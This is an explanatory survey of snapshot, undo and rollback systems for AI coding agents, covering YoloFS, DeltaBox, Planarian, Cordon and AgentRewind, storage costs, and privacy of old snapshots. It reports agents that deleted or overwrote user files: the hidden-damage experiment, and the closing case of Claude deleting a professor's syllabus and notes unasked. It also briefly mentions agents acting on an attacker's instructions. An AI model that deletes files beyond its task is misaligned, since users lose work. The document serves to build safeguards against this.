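The upper layer of an overlay has the same folder structure as the originals, so a renamed file has to be copied to its new place. YoloFS avoids this by storing contents and names separately. The contents of new and changed files go into a flat file store, a single folder in which every item has a number instead of a name. A map in the kernel's memory, called the override tree, connects paths to contents. A path can lead to a numbered item in the store, to a location in the base, or to nothing if the agent deleted what was there.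 If the map has no entry for a path or for a folder above it, the agent gets the original file.

YoloFS also keeps a journal, a file to which it only adds lines. It uses three kinds of record for changes. A stage record (S) connects a path to an item in the store, a delete record (D) marks a path as absent, and a rename record (R) moves whatever was at one path to another. Each of these records also contains what the path pointed to before the change.

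The researchers illustrate this with six system calls on a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`:

| What the agent's program does | Journal record | Change to the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens `a/x` and empties it | S: `a/x` is item 1; before, the original `a/x` | `a/x` leads to item 1 |
| 2. Writes new text to `a/x` | None | None; the text goes into item 1 |
| 3. Deletes `a/y` | D: `a/y`; before, the original `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing |
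| 4. Renames `a/x` to `a/y` | R: `a/x` to `a/y`; before, item 1 and nothing | `a/y` leads to item 1, `a/x` to nothing |
| 5. Creates a folder `c` | S: `c` is item 2; before, nothing | `c` leads to item 2 |
| 6. Renames the folder `a` to `c/b` | R: `a` to `c/b`; before, the original `a` and nothing | `c/b` leads to the original folder `a`, and `a` to nothing |

The agent now finds a folder `c/b` with two files, `y` and `z`. On the disk, `a` still contains `x`, `y` and `z`, all unchanged. No step touched `z`, and the map has no entry for it, but the agent can open it as `c/b/z` because `c/b` leads to the original folder. The last step needs one journal record whether `a` contains three files or 15,000 photographs.

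### Going back to an earlier command

The journal alone would not preserve older contents, so if the agent wrote to item 1 again, its earlier text would be lost. YoloFS prevents this with a generation counter, which starts at 0. Every item in the store is labeled with the counter's value when it was created. By default, YoloFS adds a snapshot marker to the journal and raises the counter by one after each command.

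Suppose the six calls above came from one command, and the next command adds a line to `c/b/y`. Item 1 belongs to generation 0 and the counter is now at 1, so YoloFS leaves item 1 unchanged and puts the new version in item 3. A stage record lists item 3 as the current version of `c/b/y` and item 1 as the previous one. If the same command writes to the file again, YoloFS writes directly to item 3, because the generation hasn't changed.

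To undo the second command, the agent picks the marker before it. The command-line program replays the journal up to that point, rebuilds the map and passes it to the kernel, so `c/b/y` leads to item 1 again. Zhong and colleagues call this travel. It erases nothing; the return becomes another marker in the journal, and item 3 stays in the store. The user can inspect the abandoned attempt, and the agent can return to it if going back was a mistake. In later replays, the program skips any stretches the agent has abandoned.

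The kernel holds only the current map, so it can open a file without searching through old snapshots, and reading doesn't slow down even after hundreds of them.

### Review, commit and abort

None of this has changed an original file yet. When the agent has finished, the user runs `yolo review`, which compares the map with the base and lists what the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. After the six calls in the table, it would report that `a` became `c/b`, `x` is deleted and `y` is modified. This list shows only the net result. The agent deleted the original `y`, and the file now called `y` started out as `x`. The list is still more reliable than a prediction made from a command, because the changes already exist in the staging area.

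The user can then abort, commit or leave the changes staged for later. After an abort, YoloFS empties the map, the store and the journal, and it has nothing to restore because the originals never changed. During a commit, the program makes the base match the map by putting stored items at their paths, moving renamed originals and deleting the files that the map marks as absent. If the agent swapped the names of two files, moving either one directly to its new name would overwrite the other, so the program moves them to temporary names first.

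YoloFS protects files only until the commit, when staged deletions remove the real files. A user who didn't read the list of changes before then still needs a backup.

The agent can take snapshots and switch between them, but only the user can commit or abort. If agents could commit, staging would protect the user only from mistakes the agent recognised, and agents often miss the damage they do. An agent following an attacker's instructions could also commit the damage at once.

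The agent's programs run under the user's account, so YoloFS identifies them by their root folder. If a program's root folder is the YoloFS view, the program belongs to the agent, and the kernel module rejects its attempts to commit, change access rules, or answer permission requests.

### Eleven commands with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would catch its own accidents if it could see which files a command had changed. They wrote 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly destroys something. The clean-up command also deletes the README file, the data migration empties tables of data, and the test runner deletes the sample files the tests need. The researchers asked the agent to run the command as if it were an ordinary chore, then checked the project folder.

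The tasks have four levels of opacity, from a single readable script to a compiled program without source code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted all of them with and without YoloFS. With YoloFS, it received a list of created, modified and deleted files after every command and could return to an earlier snapshot. The researchers did not tell it to look for damage.

| Where the damage was hidden | Tasks | Claude Code alone | Claude Code with YoloFS |
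|---|---|---|---|
| In one readable script | 3 | 3 failed | 2 undone, 1 accepted |
| In a script called by a build file | 3 | 3 failed | 2 undone, 1 accepted |
| Behind three or more levels of scripts | 2 | 2 failed | 2 undone |
| In a compiled program | 3 | 2 failed, 1 asked the user | 2 undone, 1 accepted |

In the 8 tasks where the agent undid the damage, it usually reacted to the list first and investigated the cause afterwards. When a command that was supposed to tidy the code's layout deleted two documentation files and rewrote two source files, Claude undid the changes before reading the script. Claude had no script to read for the compiled linter, which is supposed to check code for errors, but it remarked that deleting two files "seems unusual for a linting tool" and undid the changes. With YoloFS, the opacity of the command made no visible difference, but two or three tasks per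 opacity level are too few to rule one out.

Claude accepted the changes in the other three tasks:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a folder named `staging` and then deleted the original `src` folder. Claude noticed the deletion and took it for normal deployment behaviour.
- An installation script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with default settings. Claude judged the new contents safe and expected for an installation.
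- A compiled program that was supposed to repair settings reset two settings files. Claude read both files and took the changes for the repairs.

In all three cases, the damage resembled what the command was supposed to do. An installer often writes settings, for example, whereas a linter has no reason to delete files. The deployment script was among the easiest to read, but that didn't help because Claude saw the deletion and misjudged it. The installation case would probably do the most harm in practice, since many projects keep no other copy of `.env`.

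YoloFS still held all three changes in staging, with the originals intact, and the researchers call these cases "user-correctable". The experiment had no human reviewers, so the term means only that a user could have rejected the changes. Someone who has just asked for a deployment may well treat a moved source folder as unremarkable, as Claude did.

Three other agents attempted the tasks without YoloFS. GitHub's Copilot CLI failed 10 of the 11, and in the other it read the packaging scripts, recognised the danger and asked the user. Google's Gemini CLI failed 9 and couldn't run the command in the other 2, so it avoided the damage but didn't complete the task. Codex's sandbox blocked the command in all 11, and Codex asked for permission to run it outside the sandbox. The researchers count these as "asked user", neither a success nor a failure, because the request showed the command but not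 its hidden effects. That's reasonable, but the experiment therefore doesn't establish how a Codex user would have fared.

The projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them that small so that an agent could easily inspect everything before running the command, which makes the failures without YoloFS more striking. Their small size also makes the successes with YoloFS less impressive, because two deleted files stand out in a list of four changes. The researchers' own speed test, which included building the Linux kernel, ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. An agent or a user might overlook two deletions in a list that long.

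All 11 commands did damage, so the experiment also couldn't measure how often an agent would undo a legitimate change that looked odd. In a separate test, Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, but each task was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file the user had named.

### What staging leaves out

YoloFS runs only on Linux kernels 6.8 and 7.0. Shumer and Davidov's wife both had Macs, and the Antigravity user who lost a D: drive had Windows, so none of them could have installed it.

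Staged work is also invisible to programs outside the YoloFS view. If an agent rewrites a letter and the user opens it in their word processor, they see the old text until they commit the change. They may edit the old text without realising that a newer version exists. A commit puts the agent's version at that path, and Zhong and colleagues leave resolving conflicts to other systems, so the user's edit could be lost. AgentFS has the same separation, but Turso lets the user join the agent's session from a second terminal and work with the changed files there.

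Travel restores files but not the programs that are using them. A Python session that read a file before the rollback still has the discarded contents in memory and may write them back. DeltaBox, built by Dong and colleagues, restores both together. At each checkpoint, it freezes the overlay's writable layer, adds a new one on top and keeps a suspended duplicate of the agent's process. To go back, it switches to the earlier set of layers and resumes from the duplicate, which takes a few milliseconds. Ordinary OverlayFS can't change its layers while programs have files open, so Dong and colleagues had to modify it.

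DeltaBox, however, is meant for agents that try many solutions to one problem and abandon most of them, and for training models on large numbers of such attempts. It runs in a virtual machine and protects only the folder with the task's code. According to Zhong and colleagues, it does not show what each command changed.

To save memory, DeltaBox can skip most of the checkpoint after commands it lists as harmless, such as `cat` and `grep`. These commands accounted for 77% of checkpoints in one measurement. DeltaBox still checks the writable layer for changes and freezes the layer if it finds any, so no files are lost if a listed command turns out to change them. Combining a list with a check in this way would be useful in any coding tool.

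A snapshot can't make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS has to stop some reads before they happen. By default, it asks the user before a command opens anything in their home directory, and the command waits for an answer. If none comes in time, YoloFS denies access.

None of these systems can undo external effects. DeltaBox keeps an agent's network connections alive during a rollback, but it doesn't reverse changes at the other end. Dong and colleagues note that an agent can repeat a download, but undoing a database write requires support from the database, such as a transaction that it can still cancel.

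This applies even to a database on the user's own computer. To empty a table, an agent sends a request to the database server, which changes the files. If the user started that server outside the YoloFS view, its writes go directly to the disk, and `yolo review` does not list them.

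## What snapshots cost in storage and time

YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command and Cline takes one after every tool call, so a day's work with an agent can produce hundreds. Each takes some disk space and may make the agent wait. If snapshots take up too much space or cause too much delay, users or developers turn them off. Nous Research, which makes the coding agent Hermes, turned checkpoints off by default when it rewrote its checkpoint system. Its *Checkpoints and /rollback* gives two reasons: most users never roll anything back, and the stored files take up noticeable space over time.

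### Simple formulas and an example

The costs depend mainly on how much data the tool has to copy.

| Method | Extra disk space | Time to take one snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | Number of snapshots × project size | Project size ÷ copying speed |
| Copies of changed files | Total size of the changed files, added up over all snapshots | Size of the changed files ÷ copying speed |
| Shadow Git repository | One compressed copy of the project, plus compressed copies of the changed files | Number of files × time to check one, plus size of the changed files ÷ speed of hashing and compression |
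| Copy-on-write | Old data that programs have since replaced or deleted | Very little, whatever the size of the project |

Storing 200 full copies of a 10 GB project would take 2 TB, which is more than many laptops can hold. If the agent replaces 50 MB of data between one snapshot and the next, 200 copy-on-write snapshots would take about 10 GB (200 × 50 MB) on top of the project itself, because they share unchanged data.

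The two methods in the middle of the table can use close to either amount of storage, because they store a new copy of the whole file even if only part of it changed. If the 50 MB are spread over small source files that the agent rewrites completely, the changes also take about 10 GB. If they are part of a single 1 GB database file, 200 snapshots need 200 GB. Git can later store similar versions of a file as differences, but by default it doesn't try this with files above 512 MB.

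Copy-on-write snapshots can also take up a lot of storage. If the agent rebuilds the program between snapshots and replaces 2 GB of build output each time, the snapshots hold another 400 GB of files that nobody will want back. Tools therefore have good reason to leave out ignored files, even though this also leaves out `.env`.

Copying also takes time. If a harness copies a 4 GB video at 500 MB/s before an agent overwrites it, the copy takes 8 seconds. A clone that shares its blocks with the original avoids this initial copy, but the disk still needs up to 4 GB more if the agent then replaces the whole video.

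A snapshot in a shadow Git repository takes time even when nothing has changed, because Git has to check every file for changes. If each check took 10 microseconds, checking 100,000 files would take one second, and 200 snapshots would take more than three minutes. Zhong and colleagues argue that these checks would make Git slow if it were extended to every file an agent can reach.

### Measurements of YoloFS

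Zhong and colleagues tested their filesystem, YoloFS, on a server with a 16-core processor, 128 GB of memory and a solid-state drive. The drive used Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem without built-in snapshots. They compared YoloFS with plain Ext4, with OverlayFS and with BranchFS, a research filesystem for agents that also works in layers but runs outside the kernel. In the first test, a single program read and wrote a 1 GB file 4 KB at a time. The table shows Ext4's speed and how much faster or slower the others were.

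| Operation | Ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read from disk | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read from memory | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read from disk | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read from memory | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

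The YoloFS results are all within the variation of the Ext4 measurements, so the test found no slowdown. But the file was already in the staging area when the test began. YoloFS copies a file there when a program first opens it for writing, even if the program only adds one line. On Ext4, which can't share blocks between files, copying the 4 GB video would therefore still take 8 seconds. Each later command that changes the video presumably requires another copy.

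In the second test, the researchers took one snapshot after another and overwrote ten files each time. OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because its list of layers became too long for the kernel to accept. By then, creating new files and reading untouched ones had already slowed on OverlayFS and BranchFS, but not on YoloFS. YoloFS commits took longer as snapshots accumulated, but they were still faster than those of the other two.

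The third test was closer to real work. The researchers set up a working copy of the Linux kernel's source code and built it. For each patch in a real series, they searched and read the relevant files, made the changes, rebuilt the kernel and recorded the result in Git. YoloFS was as fast as Ext4 until the end, when it took 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS, partly because it has to be mounted again with new layers for every snapshot. BranchFS added more than two minutes to a build that normally takes 20 seconds, and a bug then kept it from finishing the test.

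### Taking snapshots while the model responds

An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to produce the next tool call. Its previous commands have usually finished when the wait begins, so the harness can take a snapshot while the model responds. The snapshot delays the user only if it takes longer than the response, and only by the difference. If the model takes five seconds, a two-second snapshot causes no delay, and the eight-second copy of the video delays the next tool call by three seconds.

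*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the agent's tools in a sandbox and starts each snapshot in the background. Planarian freezes the programs in the sandbox, saves their memory and files, and lets them continue. If the next tool call arrives before the snapshot is complete, the call waits, so no command can change the files halfway through. To keep the snapshots short, Planarian stores the files on ZFS and usually saves only the memory that has changed since the previous snapshot.

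The researchers measured the delay by replaying an agent's recorded tool calls without snapshots, with Planarian's snapshots, and with full snapshots. A full snapshot saved all the memory of the running programs and every change to the sandbox's original files. On nine system-administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks for agents, Planarian added about 1% to the completion time and full snapshots added 20%. On 16 build and configuration tasks from DevOps-Gym, a similar collection, Planarian added less than 3% and full snapshots added 59%. The full snapshots and rollbacks in DevOps-Gym took about 24 times as long as Planarian's, too long to finish while the model was generating its responses.

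These percentages don't show how much a coding tool would save by switching to copy-on-write, because both kinds of snapshot include the memory of running programs, which the checkpoints of Claude Code, Cline and similar tools leave out. The percentages also depend on the model, since faster responses leave less time to take a snapshot while waiting for it, as Guo and colleagues point out. In another test, with 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3%, partly because the harness sometimes sent several requests in a row without waiting for the model.

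Claude Code and Hermes both copy files only after receiving the tool call. The model has already responded by then, so the copying can't overlap with its response and adds to the wait. Claude Code's copies are usually so small that nobody notices the delay, but Hermes may have to scan a whole project first.

Large files can make even a background snapshot too slow. The Codex change *feat: warning for long snapshots* added a message for users whose repository snapshot takes longer than expected. It suggests listing large files in `.gitignore` or turning off the undo function. Either would speed up the agent, but the user could restore fewer files.

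### Snapshots that filled the disk

In March 2026, users of the code editor Cursor found that its snapshot folder was filling their disks. The folder contained pack files, in which Git bundles the stored versions of many files. One user in the forum thread *.pack eating up disk space* found that a single project had accumulated 213 of them, totaling 122 GB, in about three days. Another had 72 pack files of more than 1 GB and 306 of at least 500 MB, or at least 225 GB in total. A third reported that Cursor had used 300 GB and crashed the computer.

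Cursor's staff replied that the snapshot system had no limit on disk use. They recommended emptying the folder, which would delete users' checkpoints but not their code. For some users the files came back at once. One emptthe folder, reopened Cursor and watched it grow to 44 GB. Another wrote a script to delete the snapshots every four hours, so no checkpoint could be more than four hours old. The staff later announced that an update had added a limit.

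Ordinary checkpoints can't explain these amounts. Two users saw the files grow as soon as they opened Cursor, one without an open project and the other without using the agent. Some of the data may also have been unrelated to undo. In August 2026, another user found almost 11 GiB of abandoned pack files and described them in *Codebase snapshot staging packs leak to disk on canceled push*. After reading Cursor's code, the user concluded that the editor had prepared the packs for upload to its servers. If the part of Cursor that managed the upload restarted, the pack stayed on the disk and the next attempt created a new one. This is one user's analysis, but it is detailed and the user corrected an earlier mistake in it.

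Checkpoints can also accumulate in an ordinary database. *Cursor is using 231 GB on my Mac* reports a single file of 188 GB. According to a reply on the forum, the file holds the history of chats and agent sessions along with their checkpoints. The exchange doesn't establish how much of the file the checkpoints took up. The reply recommends compacting the database first, then deleting old chats if it is still too large.

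Like Cursor, the first version of Hermes's checkpoint system had no working limit on storage. It created a separate repository for every folder the agent worked in. Its clean-up function did nothing, according to Nous Research, so the store could grow indefinitely. The current version keeps all projects in one repository, stores identical files only once, and has several limits.

### Why deleting files may not free any space

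Deleting large files, as most people do when a disk is full, frees no space if copy-on-write snapshots still hold those files. Suppose all 200 snapshots of a project include a 4 GB video. If the user deletes the video and 199 of the snapshots, they recover none of the 4 GB, because the remaining snapshot still references the video's blocks.

Clean-up can therefore make snapshots larger. DeVault (2020) describes how this happened at SourceHut, a service that hosts Git repositories. SourceHut had planned its disk space based on how fast it had measured its filesystem snapshots growing. It then introduced a job that ran Git's clean-up on some of the repositories every 20 minutes. Git had rarely deleted data before, but the job deleted data that older snapshots had to keep, so the snapshots grew much more than planned.

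Shadow Git repositories hold their own copies of files, so deleting a video from the project frees its space there but leaves the copy in the repository. Red Hat gives an example from an ordinary Git repository, where someone adds two versions of a binary file and removes each one. Git keeps both versions in its history in case somebody needs them.

Deleting a snapshot may not free space immediately. In the backup program restic, the command `forget` removes a snapshot from the list, but its data stays in the store until the user runs `prune`, which deletes data that no remaining snapshot uses. Hermes also drops old checkpoints as it takes new ones but leaves the clean-up to a background job, because it can take tens of seconds on a large store.

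In IBM Bob, deleting a conversation also deletes its checkpoints, and IBM recommends deleting old tasks if checkpoints have accumulated. Kilo Code says that deleting a session in Kilo leaves the snapshot data in place until the regular clean-up removes it. That clean-up doesn't run for idle projects, so if someone deletes all their sessions to free space and then stops working on the project, the snapshots may remain for much longer than a week.

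### Passwords and personal data in old snapshots

A snapshot also keeps data that the user had good reason to delete. For example, a programmer might paste a password into a source file to test something and remove it ten minutes later. If the agent's harness took a checkpoint in between, the password is still in a hidden folder that the programmer may not know about. The same can happen with a scanned passport or with client records that a company has promised to erase.

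*Snapshots*, in the documentation for the coding agent OpenCode, warns that stored snapshots can contain the complete contents of files and tells users to treat OpenCode's data folder as sensitive. Turning snapshots off stops new ones but doesn't delete those already on the disk. Undoing a message removes it from the active conversation, but in OpenCode's words this "is not secure erasure", because the message stays in the session history and the snapshots stay in storage.

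One advantage of excluding ignored files is that OpenCode and Kilo don't keep old passwords from an ignored `.env` file, whereas a snapshot of the whole filesystem does. Any backup that can restore the file must also hold a second copy of its passwords.

Copies can also end up in places the user wouldn't expect. The abandoned packs that the Cursor user found in August included archived conversations from Codex and files from Claude Code's settings folder. Agent conversations often contain file contents and command output, so the contents of a private file may remain in them after its owner has deleted it everywhere else. According to the same user, Cursor prepares these packs only if the account's privacy setting allows it to use the code for training. The user found no sign in the logs of a successful upload.

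The practical way to deal with old copies of a password is to change the password, which makes them useless. Personal data has no equivalent fix, so someone has to find the copies and delete them.

### Limits, expiry, encryption and permanent deletion

A size limit would have prevented the full disks in March, but it makes the tool delete checkpoints the user might still need. By default, Nous Research limits Hermes's store to 500 MB in total and 20 checkpoints per project. When the store gets too large, Hermes deletes the oldest checkpoint of each project in turn but leaves each project at least one, so many projects or a few large ones could still exceed the limit. Many new checkpoints in one afternoon can also cause Hermes to delete the one from that morning, which may be the only one with the file the user is looking for.

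Hermes saves more space by not copying some things. It skips files larger than 10 MB and projects with more than 50,000 files, not counting excluded folders such as downloaded libraries. These limits make sense for source code, but the 10 MB limit would leave out most videos and many photographs. Hermes also takes at most one checkpoint of a folder per turn. If an agent writes a report and deletes it while working on the same request, no checkpoint contains the report.

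Deleting old snapshots saves space and limits how long old data survives, but it can leave users who discover damage late with nothing to restore. In the strictest example, Kiro's command-line agent deletes its shadow repository when the session ends, which is good for privacy but doesn't help someone who opens a damaged file the next morning. A compromise is to keep every checkpoint from the last day and one per day for the month before. The user could then recover an old file, though perhaps not the version from just before the accident.

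Encryption prevents a thief, or the buyer of a used disk, from reading the stored copies, but it doesn't reduce the space they need. It also offers little protection from programs running under the user's account while the store is unlocked, and the agent may be one of them. If the user forgets the password, the backup is lost. A user can deliberately destroy the key to make every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including copies on disks they no longer have, but can't use this method to remove one document and keep the rest.

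A permanent delete removes a file from every snapshot, so it can't be restored. In a shadow Git repository, the tool has to replace every stored tree that lists the file and then run the clean-up. Filesystem snapshots are usually read-only, so the user has to delete every snapshot that includes the file, which also deletes the undo history of everything else in them. Hermes has a command that clears the entire store after asking for confirmation, but its documentation lists none for a single file, so someone who wants to remove one scanned passport has to delete all their checkpoints.

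Permanent deletion has to be a separate action that the user requests explicitly. If a harness treated every deletion as permanent, its snapshots would be useless against accidents. It also can't tell whether a user who asks it to delete a passport scan wants the file removed from the desktop or erased from the disk entirely. Before deleting anything permanently, the harness should list the snapshots it will change or remove, and warn that it can't delete copies in iCloud, on a backup drive or in another agent's conversation history.

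## Restoring files and protecting the backup

Restoring a snapshot overwrites and deletes files, and users often do it in a hurry. Stopping the agent first is safer, because it may otherwise change files during the restore or attempt its own repair.

### Going back step by step

Suppose a student asks an agent to tidy her thesis folder, and the harness takes a snapshot after every command. At 10:20, the agent deletes a spreadsheet, cuts a chapter from the thesis and leaves a script behind. At 14:00, the student notices that the spreadsheet is missing.

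She needs the last snapshot that still contains the spreadsheet, because restoring an older one would also undo some of the agent's good work. To find it, she can check the middle snapshot, continue with the later half if the spreadsheet is there or the earlier half if it isn't, and repeat. With 200 snapshots, this takes at most eight checks.

Before changing anything, she saves the present state as a new snapshot, so that she can reverse the restore if it goes wrong. Then she compares the two. In a shadow Git repository at `/store`, the command is:

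```
git --git-dir=/store diff --name-status OLD NOW
```

`OLD` and `NOW` stand for the hashes of the two snapshots. The output would be:

```
D   results.xlsx
M   thesis.docx
A   tidy.sh
```

`D` marks a file that has disappeared since the old snapshot, `M` a file whose contents have changed, and `A` a new file. A full restore brings back the old versions of the `D` and `M` files and deletes the `A` files. But the list doesn't show who made each change. If the student had saved her own notes at noon, they would also be marked `A`, and a full restore would delete them. It is safer to move new files to another folder and delete them once everything else works.

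If the computer crashes halfway through a restore, the folder contains a mixture of old and new files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this problem when it applies an agent's changes. The system first writes a list of the files it is about to replace or delete. After a crash, it compares the list with the disk and either finishes the changes or undoes them. A restore tool could use the same method.

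After a full restore, the student can check the result by taking another snapshot, whose hash should equal `OLD`. A match confirms that every file Git records has its old name and contents. She should still open the thesis, because the original snapshot may contain a damaged version.

### What a restore leaves out

A matching hash doesn't mean that everything has been restored. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. The system uses a shadow Git repository to restore ordinary files in the agent's working folder. It deletes caches and build folders, which programs can recreate, and does not undo the agent's changes to `.env` files and other secrets.

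Like other shadow Git repositories, AgentRewind's doesn't keep most of a file's permissions, so a restored file may not work even if its contents are correct. For example, the login program SSH refuses to use a private key that other accounts on the computer can read. If a restore gives the key file ordinary permissions, the user can't log in to their server until they fix the permissions.

Empty folders don't come back either, and a program that expects to write into a folder named `logs` may fail to start without it.

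Git histories are harder to restore. AgentRewind's snapshots skip everything inside `.git` folders. It separately copies the `.git` folders in subfolders and can restore them, but it doesn't copy the one at the top of the working folder. A rewind therefore restores the project's older files but leaves the agent's newer commits in the top-level history, along with any damage the agent did to it. This gap hardly affected the researchers' results because only 2 of the 82 tasks in their experiment had a repository at the top, but ordinary software projects usually have one there.

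As with YoloFS, a restore doesn't change what running programs hold in memory, so the student should close her word processor first. Otherwise, saving the open thesis would overwrite the restored file.

### Cordon's rollback compared with Git's

Chen and colleagues measured how much damage different rollback methods leave behind. They wrote five scripts that each imitate an agent taking a bad step, and ran 15 trials for each method. After the rollback, they tested whether the work could resume.

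One method was Cordon, and the others used Git's own commands on the project's normal history. `git restore` and `git reset` return files that Git tracks to their last recorded state. `git clean` deletes files that Git doesn't track.

| Method | Median time for the rollback alone | Median time for the bad step, rollback and test | Median number of differences left | Work could resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
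| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| `git restore` | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` and `git clean` | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The first two Git methods left behind the files that the scripts had created, because Git wasn't tracking them. The number 73 depends on how many files the researchers' scripts created, but any agent that creates untracked files would cause the same problem. Adding `git clean` removed the extra files, but the method still failed when a script had changed file permissions. In a real project, `git clean` could also delete the user's own untracked files.

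Cordon's rollback time of 4.17 ms is a little misleading because most of the work takes place earlier. Cordon runs each command in a temporary copy of the project and keeps the changes separate until the task has passed its checks, so a rollback only has to discard them. The copying takes longer in larger projects. With the bad step and the test included, Cordon took almost 80% longer than `git restore`. Nobody would notice either delay in a project this small, so the last two columns matter more than the speeds.

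### Keeping the user's later work

The student also rewrote the conclusion of her thesis at noon, before she noticed the missing chapter. Restoring the old snapshot would bring back the chapter but replace her new conclusion with the old one.

If an agent deletes a chapter from a student's thesis and she then writes a new conclusion, she needs three versions of the file to keep both: one from before the agent's change, one from just after it, and the current one. Comparing the last two separates her changes from the agent's. Applying only her changes to the first version restores the chapter and keeps the new conclusion. Git can do this automatically for plain text if she and the agent changed different parts of the file. It can't merge Word documents this way because they are compressed packages, so she would have to restore the old version under another name and copy the chapter into the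 current one.

The version between the agent's command and the student's own edits is easy to overlook. If the harness takes snapshots only before each request, the missing chapter and the new conclusion show up as a single change, and the student has to work out which part was hers. A snapshot taken right after the agent's command keeps the two changes separate.

Selective undo reverses one change while keeping later ones. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the configuration of an agent's harness, which includes its prompts, its tools and the order of the steps that process a request. In each of 300 tasks, a second, legitimate change to the configuration followed the first, and the goal was to undo the first and keep the second.

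| What the method saved | Changes in separate parts | Changes in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| The whole configuration | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Information for an undo program written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the design of the test, since restoring a whole snapshot always discards later changes. The drop from 300 to 159 is more informative. In the second series, the two changes affected different items in the same part of the configuration, such as an ordered list. If a method saves the old list and writes it back, the item added later is lost.

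A folder of separate documents resembles the first series, and a single document with several chapters resembles the second. A file snapshot treats the whole thesis as one value, however far apart the two edits are. The percentages don't apply to personal files, because the test used small configurations of about 1 KB each, held in memory.

The third row shows EvoUndo, Sah and colleagues' own method, which never succeeded where saving the touched values had failed. They intend it for cases in which a program can't just write the old value back, but they haven't shown that it does better in those cases.

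Their other results show the risk of letting an agent write its own undo instructions. In a separate set of 600 tasks, a model produced 478 useful configuration changes, but 197 of them came with an undo that failed testing. With only basic recovery operations, the model repaired none of the 197 when the feedback named the general kind of error, and 38 when it also showed exactly what the undo had failed to restore. After the researchers added operations for restoring files, list order and several other things, the model repaired 180 with the general feedback alone. An undo also has to record whether a setting or file existed before the change. If the agent created it, reversing the change means deleting it, and a saved copy of the old contents isn't enough to show that.

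### Rolling back the agent together with its files

After a restore, the agent's conversation may still describe files that no longer exist. Zhuang and colleagues tested whether an agent does better when it can restore its files and conversation to the same earlier point.

AgentRewind saves the files and the conversation at every call to the model. When the agent concludes it is stuck, it can request a list of up to 80 earlier points and pick one. It also writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores the files, removes the later part of the conversation and inserts the note, so the agent starts again from the earlier state with a record of the approach that failed.

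The researchers built 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements, from existing collections of tasks. The agent couldn't see the full list of requirements. Each time it submitted its work, an automatic checker described only the first requirement the agent had missed. A run ended when the agent met every requirement or failed the same one five times in a row.

The researchers compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. Under "Continue", the agent kept working on the files as they were. Under "Restart", the agent began again from the original files with a record of its earlier failures. Under "Safety Review", the agent worked as in "Continue", but a second, small model could block any action it judged unsafe. The table shows the averages of three runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version.

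| Strategy | Assignments completed, GPT-5.4 | Assignments completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety Review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

All of these differences in AgentRewind's favour are statistically significant except its lead over Restart with the smaller model.

In one assignment, an agent had to repair an astronomy program and catalogue a set of images. Six of the images were deliberately broken test files that it had to leave unchanged. The agent ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six with valid images. When the agent continued from there, it tried to recreate the broken files, but its versions didn't match the originals. When it restarted the assignment instead, it got the originals back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it didn't complete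 the assignment in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the point before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time. Without the note, GPT-5.4 completed 51.2% of the assignments. When the system restored the conversation but not the files, it completed 43.9%, fewer than an agent that couldn't go back at all. Restoring only the conversation makes the agent forget changes that are still on the disk. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%, little better than "Continue". These results favour restoring both the code and the conversation when using Claude Code's `/rewind` after a failed attempt. Because its checkpoints miss most shell commands, restoring both can still leave changes that the agent no longer remembers.

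The advantage was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks that other researchers wrote. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of them and "Continue" completed 78.7%, a difference of about four tasks. The 82 assignments contain many steps that are hard to reverse, such as rewriting a Git history, so they suit a system that can go back.

The experiment also measured whether agents completed their work, not whether they recovered personal files. The agent received repeated error reports from an automatic checker, which nobody runs on a folder of photographs. In the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents often failed to notice the damage they had done. An agent that can restore an earlier state may therefore not realize that it should, so a backup needs to still exist when the user discovers the loss, even if that is a week later.

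### A law professor's notes and a company's database

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in his old constitutional law lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude reported that it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a year of class notes. It had found one wrong page reference but hadn't corrected it. Baude hadn't asked it to reorganise any files, and the cause of the deletion is unknown.

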